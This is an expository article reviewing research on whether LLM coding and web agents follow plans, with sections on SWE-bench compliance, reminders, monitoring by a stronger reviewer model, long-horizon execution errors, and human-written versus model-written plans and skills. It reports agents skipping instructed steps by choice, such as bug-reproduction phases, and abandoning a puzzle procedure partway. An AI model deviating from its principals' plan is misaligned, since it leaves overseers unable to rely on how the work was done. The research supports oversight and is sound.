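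The reordered plan required agents to go straight from navigation to patching. DeepSeek-V3 often did this, but it also did so without a plan, so the result does not show that the plan changed its behavior. Only a plan change that requires something a model does not usually do can show that.

The software may also have scored the reordered plan incorrectly, because its labelling rule treats any new test after the first edit as validation. If the rule applied unchanged here, an agent that patched first and then wrote its reproduction test, as instructed, would seem to have skipped reproduction. It would score 0.75 for phases, 0.75 for order and 1 for phase fidelity, or about 0.83 overall, whereas an agent that ignored the new order would score 0.91. The result for Devstral-small still holds, because the model visited nearly every phase and so must have written tests before its first edit. The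 other models' scores under this plan are harder to interpret.

Adding a summary at the end was the least disruptive change. Overall compliance and success stayed about the same for every model except DeepSeek-R1, probably because the summary comes after the repair is finished. Running existing tests at the start caused more trouble for DeepSeek-V3. The tests' long output seems to have led it to fix the test environment instead of the bug.

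### Reminders

Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan every five steps to counter its shrinking share of the prompt. The reminders reduced violations and raised success, including on issues where the standard plan had given the same result in all three rounds.

Some models skip phases of the plan, such as reproducing the bug before patching the program, even when they are reminded often, so forgetting does not fully explain why they skip them. Frequent reminders brought only Devstral-small close to full compliance, and it already followed the plan's phases closely. With reminders, DeepSeek-V3 visited about 80% of the phases, and GPT-5 mini visited 71% in the runs that resolved their issue and 75% in the others.

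Reminders are still attractive to someone who wants control, since they take little compute and repeat the author's own words. A more elaborate method is to have a stronger model review the run every five steps and recommend what to do next. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan et al., 2026) tested this on the Python issues in SWE-bench Pro, and success rose by between 2 and 13 percentage points, depending on the model. But the reviewer sometimes gave bad advice. In one run, the agent opened the code containing the bug at step 10, but the reviewer wrongly concluded that it hadn't found the bug and recommended more exploration. By the time the reviewer suggested a patch, after step 15, the agent had already decided to stop. Reminders avoid this kind of mistake but can't adapt to the run.

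### Better results without close adherence

All four models resolved more issues with the standard plan than without it. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini resolved only slightly fewer without the plan, as expected from their habits. The DeepSeek models had larger drops, and DeepSeek-R1 had the largest, although it had followed the plan least.

A plan can improve an agent's work even when the agent doesn't follow it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the plan's text guides the model's reasoning even when the model skips phases. Without the plan, the DeepSeek models' runs were shorter and simpler, which fits the idea that they settled on a patch too early. This is good news for a company that only wants more bugs fixed, but less reassuring for someone who needs to know that the agent reproduced the bug.

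With the standard plan, successful runs of Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 were more compliant than failed ones, and the differences were statistically significant. The difference for DeepSeek-V3 was in the same direction but could easily be chance. These comparisons don't show that compliance caused success, because failure can also cause low compliance when a run breaks down early and misses the later phases.

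GPT-5 mini was the exception, because it tended to skip reproducing the bug on easy issues, where the description probably pointed to the faulty code. Skipping the reproduction test on these issues does little harm if the plan's author wanted it only as a way to find the bug, but it is a real omission if the company wanted a permanent record that the bug had existed.

### The harm done by incomplete and mistaken plans

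Liu and colleagues found that agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. Removing the whole plan lowered the success of Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini only slightly, but removing just the reproduction phase lowered it noticeably. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out validation, the phase in which it would normally catch and correct its bad patches. This makes sense if the models treat the plan as roughly complete. With no plan, they fall back on a workable habit, which a plan with a gap partly suppresses without replacing it.

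The finding doesn't hold equally for every model and phase. DeepSeek-V3, which tended to skip validation anyway, lost only a little when the plan omitted it. DeepSeek-R1 failed badly with the shortened plans, mostly because it wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which the software could not run, so many runs ended early. The same thing happened in 413 runs when the only change was an added summary. DeepSeek-R1's results are therefore stronger evidence that small changes to its instructions could break its tool use than that the missing phases were important.

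Even a sound plan can keep an agent from resolving an issue. Without a plan, each model resolved between 11 and 34 issues that it had failed to resolve with the standard plan. Much of this was luck, and the numbers fell to between 4 and 16 on issues where the standard plan gave the same result every time. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the agent with the standard plan wrote a faulty reproduction test, then repeatedly patched and tested the program without success. Without the plan, it skipped the test and produced a correct patch, perhaps because it had seen the solution in training.

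A more detailed plan can do more damage if it is wrong. In their work on monitoring, Liu and colleagues also tested SAGE, a system in which a stronger model reads a finished run and writes a new plan for a second attempt. These plans replaced SWE-agent's own and often specified exact lines or pieces of code. On the Python issues in SWE-bench Pro, the success rate fell from 21.8% to 18.8% with DeepSeek-V3 and from 52.5% to 50.4% with MiniMax-M2.5, but rose from 13.2% to 18.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

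In one of the Gemini runs, the new plan directed the agent to a file that did not exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for it and ended without a patch, although it had resolved the same issue under the standard plan. The executors often followed such mistaken instructions faithfully. Apart from DeepSeek-V3, they were not the models that ignored a change in the order of four broad phases, so the two results can't be compared directly. Still, agents may follow specific instructions more closely than general ones, whether or not the instructions are correct. A person who writes a detailed plan without checking the code could cause the same kind of failure.

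### Harder issues and repeated runs

On SWE-bench Pro, average compliance across all settings was 13% lower than on SWE-bench Verified. Agents gave up early on reproducing the bug and checked their patches with existing tests. The DeepSeek models often went back and forth between navigation and patching and never reached validation.

The 13% figure comes from only 31 issues. The models failed on so much of SWE-bench Pro that Liu and colleagues kept just the issues that at least one model had resolved with the standard plan. This leaves out the hardest issues, where agents might stray further from the plan. The models are also less likely to have seen the solutions to SWE-bench Pro than those to SWE-bench Verified, so their lower compliance on SWE-bench Pro could be due to harder issues or to less familiarity with them.

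Agents also behave differently from one run to the next. Over three rounds with the same standard plan, GPT-5 mini had the same outcome every time on 401 of the 497 issues, and DeepSeek-R1 on only 287. Small differences in success between two plans may therefore be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3 resolved 191 issues with the standard plan and 196 with the reordered one, but on the issues with stable outcomes its success rate fell slightly, from 38.3% to 38%. Compliance scores varied less between runs, and were nearly the same on the stable issues as on the full set.

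### Do stronger models follow plans more closely?

All four models are smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026. No one appears to have published a rerun of the eight settings on the leading models, so it is unknown how much they would respond to changes in this plan. Several later studies cover parts of the question.

Liu and colleagues' work on monitoring comes closest to a replication. They used SWE-agent with its developers' plan and the same compliance formulas, and again found higher compliance in successful runs. They also counted plan violations, in which the agent patched before locating the bug, finished without a patch, or submitted a patch without validating it.

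| Model | Success on SWE-bench Pro (Python issues) | Runs with a violation, SWE-bench Pro | Runs with a violation, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 80.7% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 43.9% | 7.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 1.9% | 6.2% |

The violation counts come from runs in which a monitor was also giving the agent advice, while the success rates come from runs without it. MiniMax-M2.5 was by far the strongest of the three models, and on SWE-bench Pro it almost never committed a violation. Harder issues made the other two models less compliant, but not MiniMax-M2.5. However, skipping the reproduction phase, as GPT-5 mini usually did, doesn't count as a violation here. The low rate could also be another case of habit, because a model optimised for coding would probably locate bugs and test its patches without instructions, and no one altered the plan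 to check this.

Stronger models still have trouble with the order of steps. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei et al., 2026) tested coding agents on 358 tasks with developer-style requirements, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it. A model generated the requirements from categories that the researchers had drawn from real developers' requests, and five engineers judged 96% of a sample realistic. On average, agents complied 46.7% of the time with instructions of the form "do this, then that", compared with 58.1% for instructions that asked for several things in no particular order. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 running in the coding tool Cline, met 70.1% of the individual requirements but met all of them in only 19.0% of tasks.

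The requirements in ANCHOR had almost no average effect on how many tasks the agents completed, with a change of 0.7 percentage points in the main comparison. Stronger models may have less need for a plan to help them do good work, since they can already fix bugs. If so, the main reason to give them one is that its author cares how the work is done. The agents in ANCHOR did not always do it the way the requirements specified.

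Newer models also follow rules less often when the rules oppose their default behaviour. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on rules for coding work. They ran tasks with a rule withheld to see what the models did by default, and used their own judgement where no such evidence was available. Claude Opus 4.7 followed 85.9% of all the rules but 78.6% of those that opposed its defaults. Every model had such a gap, and the average was 5.8 points. This understates the effect, because the opposing rules make up about half of the overall score. Compliance was roughly 12 points lower on the opposing rules than on the remaining ones. The study tested separate rules rather than an ordered plan, but studies of plans need the same design.

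More capable models do not always follow instructions more closely. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) compared two Claude models of the same generation and found that the more capable one, Opus 4.6, complied less often than Sonnet 4.6. Both models complied less as a session went on, so the case for reminders may still apply. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria et al., 2026) studied the instruction files that developers keep in their projects. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others essentially never, so the average is a poor guide to whether an agent will follow a particular instruction.

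The newer models have different habits. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) reports that on one repair task, Claude Opus 5 averaged 69.8 actions and 9.2 test runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 20.2 actions and 3.6 test runs. In the runs the study describes in detail, Claude Opus 5 ran the full set of tests after its last edit, and GPT-5.6 Sol stopped as soon as one relevant test passed. A plan that says only "validate the patch" would permit both, so an author who wants the full set of tests run has to specify that in the plan.

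## Can an agent carry out a correct plan over many steps?

A coding agent that skips its reproduction test may have chosen another route or lost track of its plan during a long run. The compliance score is the same either way, but the remedies differ. To isolate the second failure, researchers need a task with one correct route and steps the model already understands.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built such a task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The model first receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn it receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running sum. In one example, *alarm* is worth 88 and *coach* −31, so the first answer is 57. The next two words, *doubt* (−64) and *cable* (−32), bring the sum to −39. The list of words is the plan, and the dictionary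 contains all the knowledge needed to follow it. A program drew the words at random, so the task can't measure fidelity.

The researchers measured task accuracy, the share of runs with no mistake so far, and turn accuracy, the share of runs in which the latest update is correct, even if it started from a wrong sum. Only turn accuracy can show whether a model is getting worse at making updates, because a single mistake counts against task accuracy for the rest of the run.

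### How small errors add up

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the run. The chance of success over t steps is then pᵗ. To find the horizon H at which the success rate has fallen to s, set pᴴ = s and take logarithms:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99, the horizon at 50% success is ln(0.5)/ln(0.99), or about 69 steps. With p = 0.999 it is about 693.

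| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times longer. The illusion in the paper's title is that such an improvement, for example from 99% to 99.9%, looks trivial on a test of single steps. The last column is sobering for someone who wants control, because an executor with an even chance of getting through 693 steps can get through only ten with 99% reliability.

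*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that an agent following a supplied plan cannot keep succeeding as tasks get longer if its error rate stays constant and no one repairs its mistakes. It also shows that a longer plan can have a better guarantee than a shorter one if its steps are easier to get right. Under a simple model in which steps succeed independently, ten steps at 99% all succeed about 90% of the time, whereas twenty easier steps at 99.8% all succeed 96% of the time. *LEAD* (2026) found that models needed long puzzles broken into parts to execute them stably. However, Oota and colleagues found that agents kept the shortest plans intact most often. Smaller steps are easier to carry out, but having more of them gives the agent more steps to drop.

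### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The simple model overestimated accuracy over long runs. Sinha and colleagues first tested two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, giving them one word per turn and no reasoning stage (text that some models write to work through a problem before answering). All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge. Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on, so p was not constant.

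Models did the lookup and the addition almost perfectly over long runs when each was done on its own. Their accuracy fell when they had to keep a running sum, and fell further when they also had to look up the numbers. Agents face a similar demand when they have to remember which steps of a plan they have finished.

The growing text might itself have caused the fall in turn accuracy, or the models' own mistakes might have led them to make more. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the history with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

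Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text itself reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Using a bigger model largely solved the first problem but not the second. Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect after an error-free history but still got worse after one with errors. This is likely because training teaches a language model to continue a text in the most probable way, and a history full of errors probably continues with more of them.

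Sinha and colleagues also found a similar pattern in tasks other than sums. They read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that it occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These estimates are rough because it is often debatable whether a given step in such tasks was a mistake.

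In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) later tested what it takes to correct a run that has gone wrong. Serval gave Qwen3-8B, again without reasoning, a written set of rules and a ledger of 400 records to process one by one. The model had to number each record, copy and add some details, and flag any record it had seen before. It numbered every record correctly in all 20 runs. But the risk of a first error in spotting repeats rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because the later repeats were further from the records they repeated.

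Serval then changed one number in the model's history so that the count was ten too high. In all 20 runs the model carried on from the wrong number. When the software put the correct count in front of every later message, all 20 runs recovered within two steps.

Other additions did harm. Irrelevant text before each step made the model lose count in every run. When the software repeated the full rules before each step, the model made a mistake with repeats within 25 steps in all eight runs. By contrast, the coding agents of Liu and colleagues followed their plan better with reminders every five steps. The tasks and models differ too much to say which result is typical. Serval's results suggest that a reminder should include how far the run has progressed as well as the plan. The correct count came from software that already knew the answer, but a real agent would need something outside the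 model to keep track of which steps were done.

### What reasoning changed

When Sinha and colleagues turned on the Qwen3 models' reasoning stage, the models did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest two causes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may weaken its tendency to continue whatever came before. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn fresh, and the models' written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

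Ordinary models in the Gemma3 family still made more errors after a faulty history when they were told to think step by step, even if that history included written-out working. Asking models to check their earlier answers didn't reliably help, because the checking used up space and introduced new mistakes. Hiding all but the most recent turns did help, but the running-sum task is unusual because it requires only the latest total from the history. In other tasks, hiding the early turns could also hide the plan from the agent.

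Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in one response. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list of words at once, with each word counting as a step, and searched for the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning or written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 managed no more than six steps. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the simple model, GPT-5's result corresponds to an accuracy of just under 0.9999 per step. These figures are from 2025, and the developers have since replaced all of these models.

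A list of numbers can in principle be added in parallel, so addition is an imperfect test of doing steps in order. The researchers repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, where each step uses the previous result, and again found that models needed reasoning to get beyond the first steps.

Newer models still depend on writing out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that when models such as GPT-5.5 must answer without doing so, they have a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take a person about three minutes.

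Length also matters in harder work. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for simulated 3D scenes in which each event must trigger the next. GPT-6 Astra scored roughly a fifth as high on 13-stage sequences as on short ones, as did Claude Fable 5.1 running in the coding tool Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra's scores fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex tool, so part of the decline depends on the software around the model. Building these scenes requires both design and execution, and the benchmark doesn't measure them separately.

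### The puzzle dispute

A public argument in 2025 also centred on the difference between knowing a plan and carrying it out. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 and 10 need 1,023. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy collapsed to nearly zero.

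The researchers then put the solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and for a puzzle about swapping rows of checkers, so the models only had to carry out a procedure that people had given them. The models did no better, and their performance collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, because finding a solution should take much more computation than following one, and concluded that the models had limited ability to follow logical steps.

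Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the design of the tests. Models scored zero on the larger sizes of a third puzzle, River Crossing, because those had no solution. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model had written that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though Lawsen noted that the trials were few.

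The River Crossing objection is sound, but the supplied-algorithm test did not use that puzzle. The argument about length is weaker. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed before nine. Lawsen replies that the models stopped well short of the real limit. That may explain some of the failures, but Shojaee and colleagues also located the first wrong move in the models' lists, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. Writing a program that solves the puzzle shows that a model knows the algorithm, but not that it can carry out 32,767 moves without a mistake.

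The explanation that fits best, from Sinha and colleagues, is that the models failed at execution. They followed the correct procedure for many moves before failing, so they already knew it, and supplying it again could not help. A better-written plan therefore does not fix an agent that loses track of which step it is on.

Wrong moves and early stops both scored zero, but the difference matters for control. A model that makes a wrong move fails by accident, while one that lists correct moves and then stops with a remark about length has abandoned the plan. An agent with the right tools could run the program and leave the repetition to ordinary code. The agent in the billing example would surely copy its 80,000 records with a script. The drawback is that the details of the step are then inside the script, which is where the invented tax numbers were.

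Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that agents fail at long tasks less because of poor execution than because they choose whatever looks best at each step and can't undo an early bad choice. They tested this mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on questions that required following links through a network of facts. Agents that looked ahead did better than those that didn't, but they lost this advantage when the researchers forced a correct first step. Every method failed when the researchers forced a tempting but wrong one.

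These agents chose their own routes, so the result doesn't conflict with that of Sinha and colleagues. It suggests that a supplied plan can help because its author looks ahead for the agent. It also means that the whole run can fail if the author gets the first step wrong.

### Longer horizons, measured in human time

Models can complete much longer tasks now than they could in 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's original measurements, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Time horizons can't be converted into steps of the running sum. METR wants tasks that people couldn't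 easily split up, so it would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. METR's agents also find their own route and can repair their mistakes, which the simple model rules out.

The pattern of failures also does not fit the simple model. METR runs each task six times. If random slips caused the failures, an agent would succeed on some attempts at nearly every task of a given length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from particular tasks rather than from the number of chances to slip. The steps of a plan will probably follow a similar pattern, with a few failing nearly every time and many almost never failing.

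Mistakes may not become easier to repair as models improve. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, discusses the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are bad at finding by rereading their own work. Correction works better when it uses something outside the model, such as a check between steps.

The horizon figures need careful interpretation. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

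Two gaps matter more to someone writing a plan. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many additional, very short tasks. The gains are also greatest where software can check the result. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. A plan that calls for copying records therefore benefits from longer horizons sooner than one that calls for deciding which records are worth keeping.

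### Accidents and choices

Better execution removes unintended deviations from the plan, such as losing count, forgetting a step or repeating an earlier mistake. It does not stop an agent from skipping a step it can carry out and doing something else instead. In the study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 mini could reproduce bugs but usually skipped the reproduction phase.

A small extension of the simple model shows the consequence. Suppose a plan has 50 steps, and the agent decides against one of them in a fraction c of its runs. The chance that it completes the whole plan is

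p⁵⁰ × (1 − c)

With c = 0.2 and p = 0.99, that is about 48%. Raising p to 0.9999 brings it to just under 80%, and no improvement in the executor can raise it above 80%. To exceed that limit, the author has to change c by changing what the agent prefers to do or what the software allows.

Better execution makes the remaining deviations easier to interpret. A weak agent that omits the backup may have lost its place, but if an agent that can keep track of thousands of steps omits it, something in its training or instructions probably favoured leaving it out. Better execution also makes mistakes in the plan more dangerous, because a reliable agent will carry out a wrong step as accurately as a right one.

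## Do plans written by people work better than plans written by models?

As agents carry out their plans more reliably, the content of those plans matters more. A model can draft a plan in seconds, so a plan that a person spends time writing should add something the model's would lack.

A person writing a plan may have information that the model lacks. Someone at the billing company might know, for example, that refunds sit in a separate table with a misleading name. They may also make choices that are theirs to make, such as whether to move the accounts of customers who left ten years ago. The model can't look up the answer because there isn't one until the company decides. Finally, the person may be able to check a run against the plan because they know what each line was for.

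Success rates measure only how much the information in a plan helps the agent complete the task. A benchmark task has a fixed right answer, so a human plan scores higher only if it helps the agent reach that answer. If two plan authors could reasonably make different choices, the benchmark either scores one choice as wrong or leaves that decision out. A plan that its author can check scores no better than one that nobody can understand if both lead the agent to the same answer.

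### Three kinds of plan for web agents

Aghzal and colleagues compared human and model plans on 104 tasks from Mind2Web-Live, a collection of errands on working websites, such as finding the opening hours of a shop's nearest branch. Their agent, which ran mainly on the small, cheap model gpt-5-nano, worked from a human reference plan, a plan the model wrote in plain English, or a plan the model wrote in the style of PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). PDDL is a formal notation in which every action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold after it. A typical step is `(filter_by_price "low")`.

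Experts decided the content of the human plans by marking the points a successful run must pass through, but gpt-5-nano drafted the wording and the researchers corrected it.

| | Human reference plans | Model plans in plain English | Model plans in PDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average subgoals per plan | 3.04 | 5.51 | 4.39 |
| Average low-level actions | 7.08 | 11.94 | 8.89 |
| Human steps missing from the model's plan | | 4.2% | 2.2% |
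| Model steps with no human counterpart | | 29.4% | 15.4% |

The models seldom missed anything the experts had marked. The models' plans were longer because they added steps and split the experts' steps into smaller ones. In the plain-English plans, 68% of the splits turned a subgoal the agent couldn't carry out into steps it could. But splitting a subgoal that was already compact could make it harder to execute.

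Agents did best with the human plans, slightly worse with the model's PDDL plans, and worst with the model's plain-English plans. The same model wrote both the PDDL and plain-English plans, so changing the notation was enough to close most of the gap. Much of the human plans' advantage therefore seems to have come from being concise, and models can write concise plans too.

Some of the rest probably came from knowing the website. One task was to find the deals available at Great Escape, an amusement park owned by Six Flags. The human plan was to go to the park's page, then open its ticket store. The planning model had only the homepage to work from, so its plain-English plan was to look for a deals section and, if there was none, scan the pages for tickets and prices. The human plan named the right place because the experts had marked the route that a successful run takes.

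Even with the human plans, the agent completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of plans and succeeded at 36.4% of tasks. Success was lower with Claude Haiku 4.5 (29.2%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (17.3%). These are small models from 2025, and current ones would probably do much better, but the result shows how little a good plan helps a weak executor. About a third of gpt-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page. When working from the PDDL plan in the Great Escape task, it opened the menu of parks, failed to select the right one, and kept trying until the run ended on the homepage. A model judged success in these tests, and the researchers agreed with its final verdict in 43 of the 50 cases they checked.

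When an agent using a model's plan got stuck, it could replan once, either continuing from the last completed subgoal or starting over. The revised plans were less like the human ones. For plans written in plain English, the share of steps that matched a human step fell from 70.6% to 65.0%. For plans written in PDDL, the share of human steps missing from the plan rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Yet gpt-5-nano completed substantially more subgoals and tasks after replanning. Aghzal and colleagues infer that a model writes more workable plans once it has explored the site.

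The fall in resemblance may be partly an artefact of the replanning instructions, which told a model continuing an old plan to list only the remaining steps. A step the agent had already completed could therefore count as missing. A second attempt would also have raised success somewhat, regardless of the plan. Still, exploring the site gave the model some of the knowledge the experts had started with, and its plans improved without becoming more like theirs. Resemblance to a human plan is therefore a poor measure of whether a plan will work.

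The comparison also depends on which model writes the plan and in what format. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) tested only model-written plans. They selected 158 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, because an agent without a separate plan had failed each one in all 25 attempts, five with each of five models. A planner model wrote a plan from the goal and the first page, as a list of subgoals, a checklist, pseudocode or a narrative. An executor model then had five attempts at each task. When Gemini 2.5 Flash executed lists of subgoals, it solved 5.7% of the tasks at least once with its own plans and 10.7% with GPT-4.1-mini's. As an executor, GPT-4.1-mini performed most consistently when the plans were narratives, while Qwen2.5-VL usually solved the most tasks with checklists.

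Luck could account for some of the successes that Zambrano and colleagues credit to planning. They credit planning with every success because no attempt without a plan had worked, but each task had nearly 200 attempts with a plan across all the combinations and only 25 without. At least one plan led to success on 45 of the 158 tasks. The differences between formats are also small, since five percentage points is only about eight tasks, but they are large enough that any claim that human plans beat model plans has to specify which models and formats it covers.

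### Written procedures called skills

Companies increasingly give agents their procedures as skills, which are folders containing a file of written instructions for a type of task and sometimes scripts, templates or reference material. The agent sees a short description of each skill and opens the ones that seem relevant. Most skills are advisory plans in the sense used here, with some background knowledge included.

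*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks in eight fields, from finance to natural science. Each combination ran three times per task, with and without curated skills, and automatic tests scored the results. With the skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. The widely quoted figure of 16.2 comes from an earlier version of the benchmark. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points.

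The gains were largest where the models were likely to lack specialised knowledge. Gains were 28.8 points in natural science, compared with 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. On a task to identify river stations at risk of flooding, agents passed 1.9% of the time without the skill and 68.5% with it. The skill specified the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for flood frequencies and the exact function calls. This distribution was probably in the models' training data, but without the skill they tried simpler methods, so they needed to be told which method applied.

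Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. These skills typically prescribed a needlessly heavy method, replaced a better approach that the agent would have taken by default, or relied on a tool that the agent couldn't debug. The incomplete plans given to coding agents did similar harm by keeping them from using their usual, workable approach. Compact skills raised the pass rate by 19.0 points and standard-length skills by 21.5, while the longest raised it by 0.7, although only five tasks had skills that long.

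The benchmark favours the curated skills in two ways. The organisers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they chose skills from the top quarter for quality. The benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for publicly available ones. A company that writes down its own procedures may therefore gain less than 16.6 points.

Models may have written parts of the curated skills. Contributors drew the skills from public repositories or their own experience, and the organisers screened the task instructions for AI-written text but not the skills.

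### Skills that agents wrote for themselves

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills. In one session, each agent studied the task and wrote a skill without solving the task. In a fresh session, it tried to solve the task with that skill.

| Agent | No skill | Skill it wrote itself | Curated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
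| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents got worse when they wrote their own skills. An agent that writes down what it already knows gains little information, which could explain a lack of improvement but not a decline. Li and colleagues looked for another explanation in a small number of runs. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs they examined, the agent never opened or mentioned the skill. Claude Code wrote the skill and attempted the task in a single run, and writing the skill sometimes used up the run before the agent had produced an answer.

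Other self-written skills stated errors as fact. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the agent's skill said that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. The solving agent ran the script without questioning it, and its answer was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption. The organisers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the mistake was at least understandable. In the clearest success for a self-written skill, the agent had listed the faulty components and the items the test would check, so the skill was closer to an answer key than to a procedure.

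The table therefore doesn't show how much worse a model is than a person at writing procedures, because its results also reflect whether the agent found the skill and how much effort went into writing it.

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu et al., 2026) found an even wider gap. It used 20 tasks, 17 of them adapted from SkillsBench, with 100 variations in all. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which attempted every task, succeeded 10.2% of the time with no skill and 74.5% with human-authored skills. With model-generated skills, it succeeded between 27% and 31% of the time, depending on which of four generation methods was used. Those rates are averages over the six models that generated the skills.

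Part of this gap comes from how the tasks were chosen. Zhong and colleagues kept a task only if an agent usually failed without a skill and had succeeded at least once on every variation with the human-written skill. The generated skills did not have to pass such a test. About a third of the human skills also included scripts, compared with roughly 1% or less of the generated ones, so some human skills did part of the agent's work as well as describing it.

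*SkillLearnBench* also reports a rarer kind of measure, related to responsiveness. A model compared each run with a reference run in which an agent had solved the task using the human-written skill. Runs with that skill scored 84.5 out of 100 for similarity, and runs without any skill scored 70.2. The skill therefore raised similarity by about 14 points, but most of the similarity was there without it. Either the agent already tended to follow much of the human procedure, or the score is too coarse, since part of it rewards the agent simply for finishing.

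### When generated skills keep up

Other experiments found little or no advantage for human-written procedures. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of each of 22 workplace skills, one handcrafted from public sources and one generated by a model. The study tested 13 models on 382 tasks from six technology jobs. In the four jobs where skills made the most difference, the generated version scored higher in 37 of the 52 pairings of model and job, the handcrafted version scored higher in 13, and the two tied in the other 2.

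Each model got a single call per task, with no tools and no second attempt, so the test didn't involve agents as defined here. The skill was placed directly in the prompt, so models couldn't fail to open it. Skills helped much less in this setting. Even the better version of each skill raised full success by only 2.8 points on average, and some models did better without either version. GPT-5.4 Mini passed 60.0% of the infrastructure tasks without a skill, 48.7% with the generated version and 43.7% with the handcrafted one.

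Belikova and colleagues then had a model read records of earlier attempts and revise the handcrafted skills once. Success with the revised skills, which combined human and model writing, was 3.7 to 6.7 points higher than with the human-written versions alone.

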